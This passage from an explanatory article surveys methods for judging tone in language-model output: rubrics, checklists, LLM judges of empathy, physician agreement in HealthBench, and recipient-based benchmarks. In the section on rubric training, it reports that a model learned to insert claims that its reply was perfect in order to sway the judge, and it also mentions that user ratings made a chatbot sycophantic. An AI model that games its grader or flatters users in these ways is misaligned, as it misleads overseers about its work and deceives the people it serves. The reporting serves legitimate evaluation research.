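The human side of that comparison is partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who answered no would also have accepted yes. They tried a range of values taken from the models' behaviour, and the losses grew as the assumed share rose. The experiments show that relying on forced choices can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge, but how often this happens depends on how often real readers would accept both answers.

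The cheapest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If a benchmark already has thousands of forced choices, it helps to have raters revisit a small sample and give both a forced choice and every answer they find reasonable. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as full response sets did. Asking for every reasonable answer makes each rating more expensive because it takes raters more effort.

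Response sets also let whoever uses the scores decide doubtful cases. Someone writing to a grieving colleague might reject any message that a fair number of readers could reasonably call effusive, while a novelist who wants a gushing letter from a minor character would keep it.

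## Do rubrics and checklists make judgements of tone more reliable?

Asking readers for every answer they find reasonable records their doubts about a word like "effusive" but doesn't reduce them. Evaluators can also try replacing a vague question with several narrower ones. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for grading a response, and a checklist is a rubric of yes/no questions. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents software for generating checklists, claims that yes/no answers avoid the subjectivity of rating scales. For tone, whether they do depends on which questions the evaluator chooses.

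### Splitting up "be empathetic"

Suppose the condolence prompt says "be empathetic" and an evaluator turns this into six questions.

| Question about the message | Likely effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Does it acknowledge Maria's death? | Readers nearly always agree |
| Does it offer a specific kind of help? | Readers mostly agree |
| Does it avoid advice on how to grieve? | Readers mostly agree |
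| Does it avoid exclamation marks? | A program can decide |
| Does it sound sincere? | Readers now disagree about "sincere" instead of "empathetic" |
| Does its emotion suit the relationship? | Readers guess how close the colleagues are, then disagree about what suits them |

Readers agree on whether the message offers help because the evaluator has already decided that an empathetic message should do so. A reader who finds such offers intrusive can only record whether the message makes one. Asking whether the message is sincere just moves the ambiguity, because sincerity is no easier to judge than empathy. The evaluator can partly fix the question about the relationship by telling readers that the colleagues barely know each other.

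If the evaluator deletes the questions about sincerity and the relationship, agreement will rise, but the rubric will then leave out much of the tone, as a benchmark of word counts does.

The evaluator also has to combine the answers. Suppose a message passes every question except the one about sincerity.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of questions passed | 5/6, or 83% |
| All or nothing | 0% |
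| Points, with 5 for sincerity and 1 for each other question | 5/10, or 50% |
| Share passed, with no credit for fewer than four passes | 83% |

Six yes/no answers can therefore produce very different scores, even when every reader gives the same answers.

### Experts who used both methods

InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark, scores models by the share of questions passed. It has 500 instructions, which its builders split into 2,250 yes/no questions. If *mᵢ* is the number of questions for instruction *i*, and *rᵢⱼ* is 1 when the reply passes question *j* and 0 when it fails, the score is

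DRFR = Σ *rᵢⱼ* / Σ *mᵢ*

The Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR) pools the questions from all instructions, so instructions with more requirements count for more. If a model passes five of six questions on the condolence prompt and all three on a simpler prompt, its DRFR is 8/9, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' scores would give 92%.

In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether the yes/no questions made people agree more. Three experts in language processing graded five models' replies to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. For each pair of models, the researchers recorded whether each expert's grades ranked one higher or tied them. They measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

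| Instructions | Overall score | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set (25) | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Hard set (25) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| All 50 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Agreement beyond chance nearly doubled. This is good evidence that splitting up instructions helps people agree, although the order of the two methods may explain part of the gain. The experts always gave overall scores first, so that the detailed questions wouldn't influence those scores. They had therefore already read and graded every reply before answering the questions. If half the experts had started with the questions, the study could have separated the two effects.

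The experiment also doesn't show whether agreement about tone improved. Style, one of InFoBench's five constraint types, includes requests such as a "respectful tone", but Qin and colleagues don't report agreement by type. About two-thirds of the constraints in the Easy set concern content.

One Easy prompt asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. The reply is judged on three questions: is it a questionnaire, is it for hotel guests, and is it helpful to them? Qin and colleagues concede that people will struggle to agree on what "helpful" means. They wrote the Hard set partly to avoid such requirements, and included an instruction only if two experts found every requirement in it clear.

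Even so, using the questions increased agreement more on the Easy set (by 0.30) than on the Hard set (by 0.19), although Qin and colleagues describe the improvement as clearest on the Hard set. Splitting instructions into questions may therefore help with vaguer ones too, but 25 instructions per set is too few to be confident.

### When judges answer the questions

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used checklists to make LLM judges agree more with one another. People first divided each quality, such as fluency, into parts and wrote one to three questions for each part. GPT-4o then added related and more detailed questions and removed redundant or irrelevant ones. The score is the share of questions that a judge answers with "yes".

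Twelve judges graded news summaries and replies in conversations, using these checklists or a rating scale. With checklists, kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 on conversations. Part of the gain comes from having only two possible answers. When Lee and colleagues converted the judges' scale ratings of summaries to yes or no, kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.28, about a third of the gain from checklists.

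Engagingness is the quality closest to tone in these tests. One of its original questions is "Is the response friendly, polite, and empathetic?" This question still combines three qualities, since a reply can be polite without being friendly or empathetic. The next table shows agreement among three GPT judges on the conversations.

| Quality | Rating scale | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 |
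| Engagingness | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Groundedness (use of the facts supplied) | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Naturalness | 0.41 | 0.74 |

The checklist lowered these judges' agreement on engagingness, though agreement across all twelve judges rose from 0.33 to 0.44. The result also depends on the statistic, since the three GPT judges' agreement on engagingness rose from 0.07 to 0.25 when measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

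Yet the checklist scores for engagingness matched people's ratings at least as well as the scale scores did. With the checklist, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.74 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.61 to 0.74 for GPT-4o, and stayed at 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. A judge's checklist score averages its answers to 31 questions, so disagreements about single questions can partly cancel out.

Weighting those 31 questions equally gives more influence to whatever was easy for the language model to elaborate. Lee and colleagues tried learning a weight for each question from people's ratings of summaries, but this produced no reliable improvement.

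They also had three people answer the relevance questions for 100 summaries, and agreement was 0.53. This doesn't show whether the checklist helped or hurt agreement, because the three people didn't also rate the summaries on a scale. The summaries' original raters did use a scale, and Lee and colleagues put their agreement at about 0.7, but the two figures cover different people and qualities. Relevance is also much less a matter of taste than warmth, since readers can check whether a summary covers an article's main points.

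### Do checklists help at all?

Writing questions by hand for every prompt is slow. TICK, a method Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model write two to eight questions for each instruction. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) credit TICK with bringing LLM judges' scores closer to people's, but argue that researchers had not tested when judges need a checklist.

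The researchers tested six ways of generating checklists, including TICK's instructions, with eight judges. Each judge first graded every item ten times without a checklist. The researchers then added a checklist only where the judge's ten grades varied by more than a set amount.

On pairs of replies from LLMBar, using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. Grading without any checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. On InFoBench replies, which the judges scored from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

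The difference makes sense if a checklist mainly helps a judge catch what it would otherwise miss. LLMBar's pairs have a clear right answer, and a question such as "Does the reply address the original request?" can help the judge catch a polished reply that answers the wrong request. An overall quality score is more like a rating of tone, because the judge has to weigh each strength and weakness.

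The InFoBench result of 0 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the combinations used the same 250 replies. The human scores were also noisy, which could have hidden a modest improvement. Furuhashi and colleagues cite correlations between the experts of only 0.35 on the Easy set and 0.52 on the Hard set.

### Letting the person who asks set the standard

If readers disagree about what "engaging" means, the person who wrote the prompt can say what she meant. CoPrompter, the tool for professional prompt writers, helps her by suggesting several possible meanings.

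Joshi and colleagues give the example of an instruction that each piece of advice in a finance blog be easy to remember. This could mean simple language, in which case "Use a budget to track your expenses" passes and a wordier version about a "comprehensive financial management system" fails. It could also mean a memory aid, such as a rule to spend 50% of income on needs, spend 30% on wants and save 20%. The writer can add her preferred reading to the criterion, which the tool then uses to grade several replies at once.

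For the condolence message, the tool might offer "mentions a personal memory" and "uses gentle, plain language" as possible meanings of "warm". Someone who never met Maria would probably choose the second.

Eight prompt engineers tried CoPrompter in sessions of 75 to 90 minutes. Seeing their guidelines as a list of questions helped them find requirements they had forgotten or wanted to change. One participant revised an instruction after realising they had written it without much thought. Joshi and colleagues relied on interviews to compare the tool with the participants' usual methods, and didn't measure whether choosing one interpretation of a guideline made graders agree more.

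The approach works well when one person or organization has the authority to decide what the tone should be. A company can define "professional" for its own chatbot, and the grading isn't wrong just because some customers disagree with the definition. A public benchmark has nobody with that authority unless its builders appoint someone.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Meta built with Surge AI, containing 1,645 prompts written by human experts. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, which had up to 20 criteria and was reviewed by other people.

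| Part of the benchmark | Prompts | Average criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions in one message | 402 | 7.4 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier messages | 736 | 6.1 |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 9.8 |

AdvancedIF includes instructions about tone, character and audience, and some of its system prompts set a tone for the whole conversation. It therefore tests much of what IFEval leaves out. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail on typical requests.

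An LLM judge, o3-mini, checks each criterion, and a reply earns credit only if it passes all of them. This rule magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. If a reply meets all ten criteria in a rubric, and the judge is always right about nine but no better than a coin toss on warmth, the reply will fail half the time. If the score were the share of criteria passed, a mistake on warmth would lower it by at most ten points out of 100.

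He and colleagues don't report how often two experts agreed on a criterion, or whether they agreed less on tone than on length or format. They compare model judges' verdicts with experts' using the F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, scored 0.515 as a judge before training and 0.728 after training on experts' verdicts, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. These are overall scores, so a judge could reach them by doing very well on word limits and poorly on tone.

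### Training on a rubric

Meta also used rubrics as a training reward. A model trained on experts' rubrics wrote new ones for a large set of prompts. The trained judge then graded Llama 4 Maverick's replies. A reply received a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex instructions | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, earlier messages | 51.0 | 56.4 |
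| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The average score on AdvancedIF rose by 6.7 points. Scores improved most on system prompts, but that category also includes safety, length and language, so tone may account for little of the gain. The test used a different judge from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned the training judge's quirks. However, people didn't rate the replies.

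Surge AI concludes that training on whether a model did what someone asked works better than training on counts of capital letters. This may be true, but He and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on countable constraints, so their results don't show it.

Models can also game rubrics. In Meta's early experiments, training led Maverick to add claims such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", apparently because they swayed the judge. The researchers say they solved the problem by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-assessment and one against replies that break off mid-sentence.

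One of their examples is a request for an invitation to a four-year-old's party, in the voice of a friendly dragon and with only five exclamation points. The model trained with the unimproved judge wrote the invitation, then repeatedly rewrote it while discussing how many exclamation points it had used. The model trained with the improved judge wrote a clean, cheerful invitation but used ten exclamation points, an error that a program would have caught by counting them.

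### Physicians and the HealthBench criteria

HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is one of the largest experiments with rubrics. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience practising in 60 countries helped define the criteria, write the rubrics and check the automated grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

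The grader, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is its total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible. *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark for Chinese medical models, instead gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of its 30 criteria.

Communication is one of the five qualities HealthBench covers, along with accuracy, completeness, awareness of context and instruction following. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) mentions length and level of detail as elements of communication, and gives avoiding technical jargon as an example of a criterion. These three are more concrete than "communicate well", but a reply could satisfy them all and still sound indifferent to a frightened patient.

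To test the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's measure, physicians agreed with one another and with GPT-4.1 between 55% and 75% of the time. The paper also analyses the 60,896 individual judgements, which cover 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. Two physicians judged most pairs, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all pairs.

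Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds respectable, but the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Treating every case as having two raters gives

*pₑ* = 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

κ ≈ (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

People rating the politeness of office emails on a five-point scale had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the physicians didn't come close to full agreement even with yes/no criteria and professional training.

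Disagreement varied little by subject, from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those about seeking more context. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, even though medical training might be expected to settle the answer. They disagreed slightly more on criteria with more evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

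The physicians were similarly strict. Differences in strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their answers, far less than the 30% in the invented ratings by Dora, Emil, Fay and Gus. Yes/no questions may leave a reader less room to be generally harsh, but the physicians didn't also use a rating scale for comparison.

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate how much physicians disagree. They attribute 81.8% of the variation to individual cases and treat it as physicians' differing reactions to those cases, plus inconsistency. But their statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion and none for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad replies. A kappa of 0.36 implies that physicians share about 36% of the variation. The criteria account for 16 of those 36 points, so roughly 20 of the 82 points probably reflect real differences between replies.

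Their most useful finding is that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording as when it contained no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests that telling graders more about the situation, such as how well the sender of a condolence message knows the recipient, could reduce disagreement. The benefit may be small, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

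### Replacing a quality with its signs

The main objection to rubrics is that they can bring back construct under-representation. Take the four questions about the condolence message on which readers would mostly agree, and apply them to two messages:

- "I understand that Maria has died. I can cover your shift on Tuesday."
- "I keep thinking of the afternoon Maria taught us all to make dumplings. There's no need to reply."

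The first message passes all four questions because it acknowledges the death, offers specific help, gives no advice and has no exclamation marks. The second passes only the two about advice and exclamation marks, because it doesn't mention the death directly or offer help. Many readers would still find the second more empathetic, but graders who used the checklist would agree almost perfectly in ranking the first higher.

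Adding a question about personal memories would fix this example, but it would also lower the score of a kind message from someone who never met Maria. A message can show empathy in many ways, and few messages need to use them all.

Furuhashi and colleagues found a possible sign of this problem. They removed questions from checklists one at a time to see which ones made a judge's scores agree less with people's. When they reviewed a sample of these questions by hand, more than 85% looked sound. Of those, 77% overlapped with questions that people had written for the same purpose. They take this as evidence that people rate inconsistently and need more objective criteria.

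But people's overall ratings may also reflect qualities that the checklist lacks. Someone could consistently give the message about dumplings a high mark even though it offers no help. If the same people rated the replies again and their ratings stayed the same, the missing qualities would be a more likely explanation than inconsistency.

### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical schools debated this question decades earlier. In many clinical examinations, students move between stations and interview actors playing patients, and an examiner marks them. The examiner can tick off each correct question or action on a checklist, or give a global rating of how well the student did. Checklists seemed fairer because they left less to the examiner's opinion.

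In *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity* (1991), van der Vleuten, Norman and De Graaff reviewed the evidence and concluded that objective methods aren't inherently more reliable than subjective ones. They also warned that detailed checklists could trivialize an examination's content. An examination's reliability depends heavily on how many cases each student sees, because a student who handles one case well may handle the next badly. A checklist doesn't remove this variation, just as a word counter doesn't remove the error from a benchmark's choice of prompts.

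Hodges, Regehr and colleagues tested validity directly in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999). They had 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors interview actors playing patients. An examiner scored each interview with both a checklist and a global rating. The practising doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

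A likely reason is that experienced doctors skip questions they don't need, while a checklist rewards thoroughness. The dumplings message loses marks in a similar way. The checklist and the global rating aren't perfectly comparable, because the checklist recorded what the doctors covered and the global rating assessed how they conducted the interview. Still, a school that relied on the checklist would have ranked its students above practising doctors.

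Regehr and colleagues had compared checklists with global ratings in 1998, also in a clinical examination. Experts' global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next than checklist scores, and better at separating candidates by level of training. The global ratings were no more reliable or valid when the examiners also filled in a checklist.

These results support overall ratings by people who know the task well, but not necessarily scores out of five from any available crowdworker. Expertise in condolence messages is harder to certify than expertise in surgery, but people who have recently received many of them may be the closest equivalent to expert raters.

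## Can language models judge tone?

If people who know a task well are its best raters, an LLM judge should agree with them. They disagree with one another, so the judge only needs to agree with them about as much as they agree among themselves. Suppose two grief counsellors rate the warmth of condolence messages and their kappa is 0.50. A judge whose kappa with each counsellor is also 0.50 does the job about as well as either of them. If the counsellors' kappa were 0.90, the same judge would be a poor substitute.

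In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing models with experts and show how scores can mislead without that comparison. They took the median of three experts' ratings as the right answer and scored the experts against it. The experts' average F1 was 64 out of 100 on a three-point scale and 32 on a seven-point scale. The second score is lower because an exact match is harder with seven options, so a judge with an F1 of 32 on that scale might be as good as the experts.

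### Judging one constraint at a time

A benchmark that includes tone needs a judge that can decide whether a reply meets a single constraint. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 653 constraints from 141 prompts. A small model wrote the replies, and people labelled each constraint as met, partly met or not met. Seven language models then labelled the same constraints, four of them both with and without written-out reasoning.

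The judges' accuracy ranged from 77% to 86%, but people had marked 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85% of the time. Only three of the 11 runs beat that. Macro-F1 is more informative because it gives each of the three labels equal weight, so it penalises a judge for missing the rarer failures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 0.850 | 0.31 |
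| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.853 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.44 |

When a reply only partly met a constraint, most judges marked the constraint as met more often than they labelled it correctly. For example, a condolence message that opens warmly but ends with a brusque line about timesheets would only partly meet a requirement for a warm tone. Partial success is probably common with tone, so this leniency matters more for tone than for a required keyword.

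Three human annotators did much better, reaching a kappa of 0.88 on the tenth of the prompts they all labelled. But that figure covers all kinds of constraint, and only 51 of the 653 constraints concern style, a category that includes tone, voice and persona. Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy by type, so a judge's score could come from its accuracy on format and content.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores tone separately. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, asks for business texts such as marketing emails and adds up to 20 constraints. Code checks length and format, and GPT-4o-mini judges the rest. On a sample of 250 replies, the model's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. Purpura and colleagues call this a high degree of reliability but don't name the statistic. If the figures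 are proportions of matching judgments, the model disagreed with each expert about three times as often as the experts disagreed with each other.

MOSAIC's tone scores can't separate a good writer from a mediocre one, because the judge found that all seven models tested used the requested tone in more than 99% of cases. One reason may be that the judge rated each text from 0 to 10 on whether it kept to the tone, and a 5, defined as "neutral", counted as a pass.

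Pass rates on two constraints also suggest that the judge is lenient. The benchmark picked each tone at random from four, one of which was "empathetic and apologetic". A separate constraint required positive, empowering language without words like "problem" or "failure". It is hard to write an apology without such words, yet every model passed both constraints more than 99% of the time. However, the judge failed between a fifth and a third of texts for unsupported superlatives. It may be stricter when it can check for a particular word.

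### Counting belongs to code

*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared three automatic scoring methods across kinds of constraint. Three experts labeled 1,000 constraints, and the study used kappa to measure how closely each method agreed with their labels.

| Constraint | Model judges its own replies | Single LLM judge | Code where possible, otherwise a different model |
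|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Format | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Keywords | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Logic and relations | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Meaning | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The language models were worse at judging length than meaning. If the reported false positive rate has its usual meaning, a model judging its own replies passed 21% of the length constraints that the experts had failed. Code should therefore do the counting, as "The Stability Trap" also recommends.

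"Meaning" covers any requirement that needs qualitative judgement, so the 0.85 isn't specific to tone. It is also unclear why the figure rose from 0.72. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to removing self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text like its own. But they also describe the single judge as a distinct model, and it reached only 0.74. If that judge was different from the model that wrote the replies, self-preference explains only a small part of the rise.

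### Twenty-one questions about empathy

Kumar and colleagues studied something much closer to tone. They used 200 conversations in which one speaker describes a personal problem and another offers support, 50 from each of four collections. Each collection has its own questions for raters, 21 in all. Three experts answered every question: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Three language models also answered the questions, as had crowdworkers, usually with little or no training.

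Agreement is measured by a weighted kappa, which counts a three-point gap between ratings as much worse than a one-point gap. The expert column gives the median kappa of the three pairs of experts. The other two columns compare the experts' median rating with the crowdworkers' average rating and with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating.

| Collection | Question about the reply | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | Gemini with experts |
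|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Shows understanding of feelings | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| | Is relevant | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| | Is easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| EPITOME | Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | Explores the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| | Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Perceived Empathy | Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
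| | … validated | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| | … affirmed | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| | … accepted | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| | … cared for | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| | … seen | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| | Gives emotional support | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| | Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| | Took effort to write | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Lend an Ear | Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| | Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
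| | Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| | Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| | Shifts attention to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| | Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Gemini's median is 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the experts and 0.33 for the crowdworkers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar results. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts.

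"Almost" is right, although 0.60 is higher than 0.58. A single expert's rating contains more noise than the median of three, so it is easier to agree with the median. Suppose one expert's reliability is 0.58, and treat the weighted kappa as a correlation and the median as an average. A fourth expert of the same quality would then have an expected agreement with the other three of

0.58 / √(0.58 + 0.42 / 3) ≈ 0.68

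Gemini falls somewhat short of that, even though its prompt included three examples that experts had scored. The experts, by contrast, had no joint training in the scoring, which would probably have raised their agreement.

Experts agreed most about things a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. Gemini tended to agree with the experts more on questions where they agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions), so a model can usually judge a question on which experts agree.

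"Dismisses emotions" is an exception. The experts agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, while Gemini scored 0.17. If dismissive replies were rare in the sample, kappa would be low even for a decent judge. But a tone benchmark exists largely to catch such replies, and builders shouldn't assume that a judge that does well on average also does well on them.

The question closest to "be warm" is whether the reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern. Gemini did well on it, and the crowdworkers did slightly better. Each figure in the table comes from only 50 conversations, with a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way at values around 0.6, so this doesn't establish that crowdworkers judge warmth better than Gemini. But it suggests that the general gap between crowdworkers and experts may not apply to warmth.

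The 21 results also overlap. Experts who thought a reply would make someone feel validated nearly always thought it would also make them feel affirmed and seen, so six rows of similar numbers in the Perceived Empathy set are closer to one finding than to six.

### What the crowdworkers saw differently

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everyone has. The study quotes explanations from four crowdworkers. One also called the reply dismissive, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged her to say more, and the fourth thought it showed understanding.

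Crowdworkers may not be poor raters of empathy, though Kumar and colleagues suggest that they may give the supporter credit for good intentions. In one collection, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they got. On six of the nine questions in that set, the crowdworkers matched these ratings better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

This might mean that ordinary readers have a better sense of how a reply feels to receive. It might also mean only that recipients and crowdworkers are both generous. Weighted kappa falls when one group scores higher than another, even if both put the replies in the same order. For two sets of ratings with the same spread *s*, a correlation of *r* and a difference of *d* between their averages,

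κ = *r* / (1 + *d*² / 2*s*²)

If two groups' ratings have a correlation of 0.40 and a spread of 1.5 points, kappa is 0.40 when their averages are equal and 0.21 when one group scores two points lower on average. The experts may therefore have ranked the replies just as the recipients did but given them all lower scores. Comparing correlations would show whether this happened.

### Asking the person in the conversation

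The person who receives a reply knows whether it made them feel cared for, while an onlooker rating it has to guess. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on that idea, using 200 conversations between 11 people and a language model on subjects such as debt, parents and breakups. The participants didn't know which of eight models they were talking to.

After each conversation, in the same session, the participant went back through it turn by turn:

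1. She tagged shifts in her mood, choosing from 20 emotions.
2. She answered at least ten yes/no questions about the reply, such as whether it gave advice before asking anything. For each, she recorded what the reply had done and what she would have preferred.
3. The model used those preferences to write a second reply.
4. She wrote the reply she would have liked to get, borrowing from the other two if she wished.
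5. She compared the three replies in pairs.

Eleven other models then read each conversation up to that turn and predicted her answers.

| What the model predicted | Lowest | Highest | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies she preferred | 45.0% | 64.6% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| What she wanted the reply to do | 76.7% | 82.7% | Mistral Large |
| What the reply had done | 83.2% | 86.2% | Mistral Large |
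| Which emotions she tagged (F1) | 0.106 | 0.141 | GPT-5.5 |
| Overall score out of 100 | 50.1 | 54.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Choosing between replies is the task most like judging tone, and the results are modest. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a chance-corrected score of 0.29, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models ranked all three replies, the rankings from five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a slight negative correlation with the participants' rankings.

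Even the best result may partly reflect a shortcut. Participants presumably often preferred the reply they had written themselves, so a model could score well by always choosing the human-written reply over the two machine-written ones, without understanding what the participant needed. For the same reason, a model that preferred polished machine prose would score below 50%.

The yes/no predictions have a different weakness, which is that a model can do well on some questions by knowing what people usually like. For example, one question asks whether the emotional tone was appropriate for the moment, and nearly everyone would prefer it to be. This weakness may explain why Claude Opus 4.7 came first at choosing between replies and last at predicting preferred behaviour. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are separate. The correlation between them across conversations was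 only −0.10, which supports that conclusion, though noisy measures can also produce a correlation near zero.

### How well could anyone do?

The standard for these predictions is how well other people can predict the same answers. In a pilot, three outsiders read seven of the conversations and predicted the participants' answers.

| Prediction | Three outsiders | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
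| Which reply she preferred | 50%, 63% and 72% | 54% |
| What she wanted the reply to do | 74%, 80% and 81% | 80% |

The models did somewhat worse than the outsiders on the first task and about as well on the second, but seven conversations are too few for a firm comparison. The outsiders agreed little with one another about which reply the participant would prefer (kappas from −0.02 to 0.23).

By chance, one of the outsiders had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. When he judged it again weeks later, he matched his own earlier choices between replies 60% of the time and his earlier yes/no preferences 80.5% of the time. This is only one case, but it suggests that the highest agreement any judge could reach with a participant may be well below 100%. A larger study could measure that limit by asking every participant to repeat their judgments.

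Models also seem weak at naming the emotions that people tag. The three outsiders had F1 scores of 0.17 to 0.19, above the best model's 0.14 on the full set. By contrast, *Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that language models match or exceed people's empathic accuracy, and concludes that words alone carry enough information to appraise emotions accurately. AttuneBench may be harder because its list of emotions includes near-synonyms, such as "scared" and "afraid", and exact matching gives no credit for choosing the wrong one.

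A score based on how close the predicted emotions were avoids that problem, but all 11 models scored lower on it for participants with a mental health diagnosis. The models averaged 0.20 for those participants and 0.31 for the others. Giving the models a participant's psychological profile didn't improve most models' overall scores.

### When the recipient is the wrong standard

The person in the conversation knows what she felt, which makes her the best authority on whether a reply suited her. She also knows things that aren't in the transcript. For example, a judge may fail to predict her reaction to advice about her brother because the transcript doesn't include the fact that they haven't spoken for years.

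A recipient's approval isn't always a good guide to quality. Thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users, who were the recipients of its replies, helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Experts can object to a reply that flatters someone into a bad decision, even if that person was delighted with it. The recipient's view should count for most for a condolence message, which aims to comfort one person, but no single recipient can provide the standard for a company's letter to ten thousand customers.

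AttuneBench also has very few recipients. Three of the 11 participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so the results depend heavily on three people's tastes. The ranking held up fairly well when Lubrano and colleagues examined each person separately, and one of the two Claude Opus models was best at predicting preferred replies for seven of the 11.

The benchmark also asks each model to write its own reply, but the participants never saw these replies. Only Mistral Large judged them, for qualities such as helpfulness and fit of tone, and its scores correlated only weakly with the measures based on participants' answers. Rankings on that part of the leaderboard therefore depend on a judge whose reliability the participants never tested.

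### Biases that affect tone

Judges can favour a reply for reasons that have nothing to do with its tone. Three such biases are well known.

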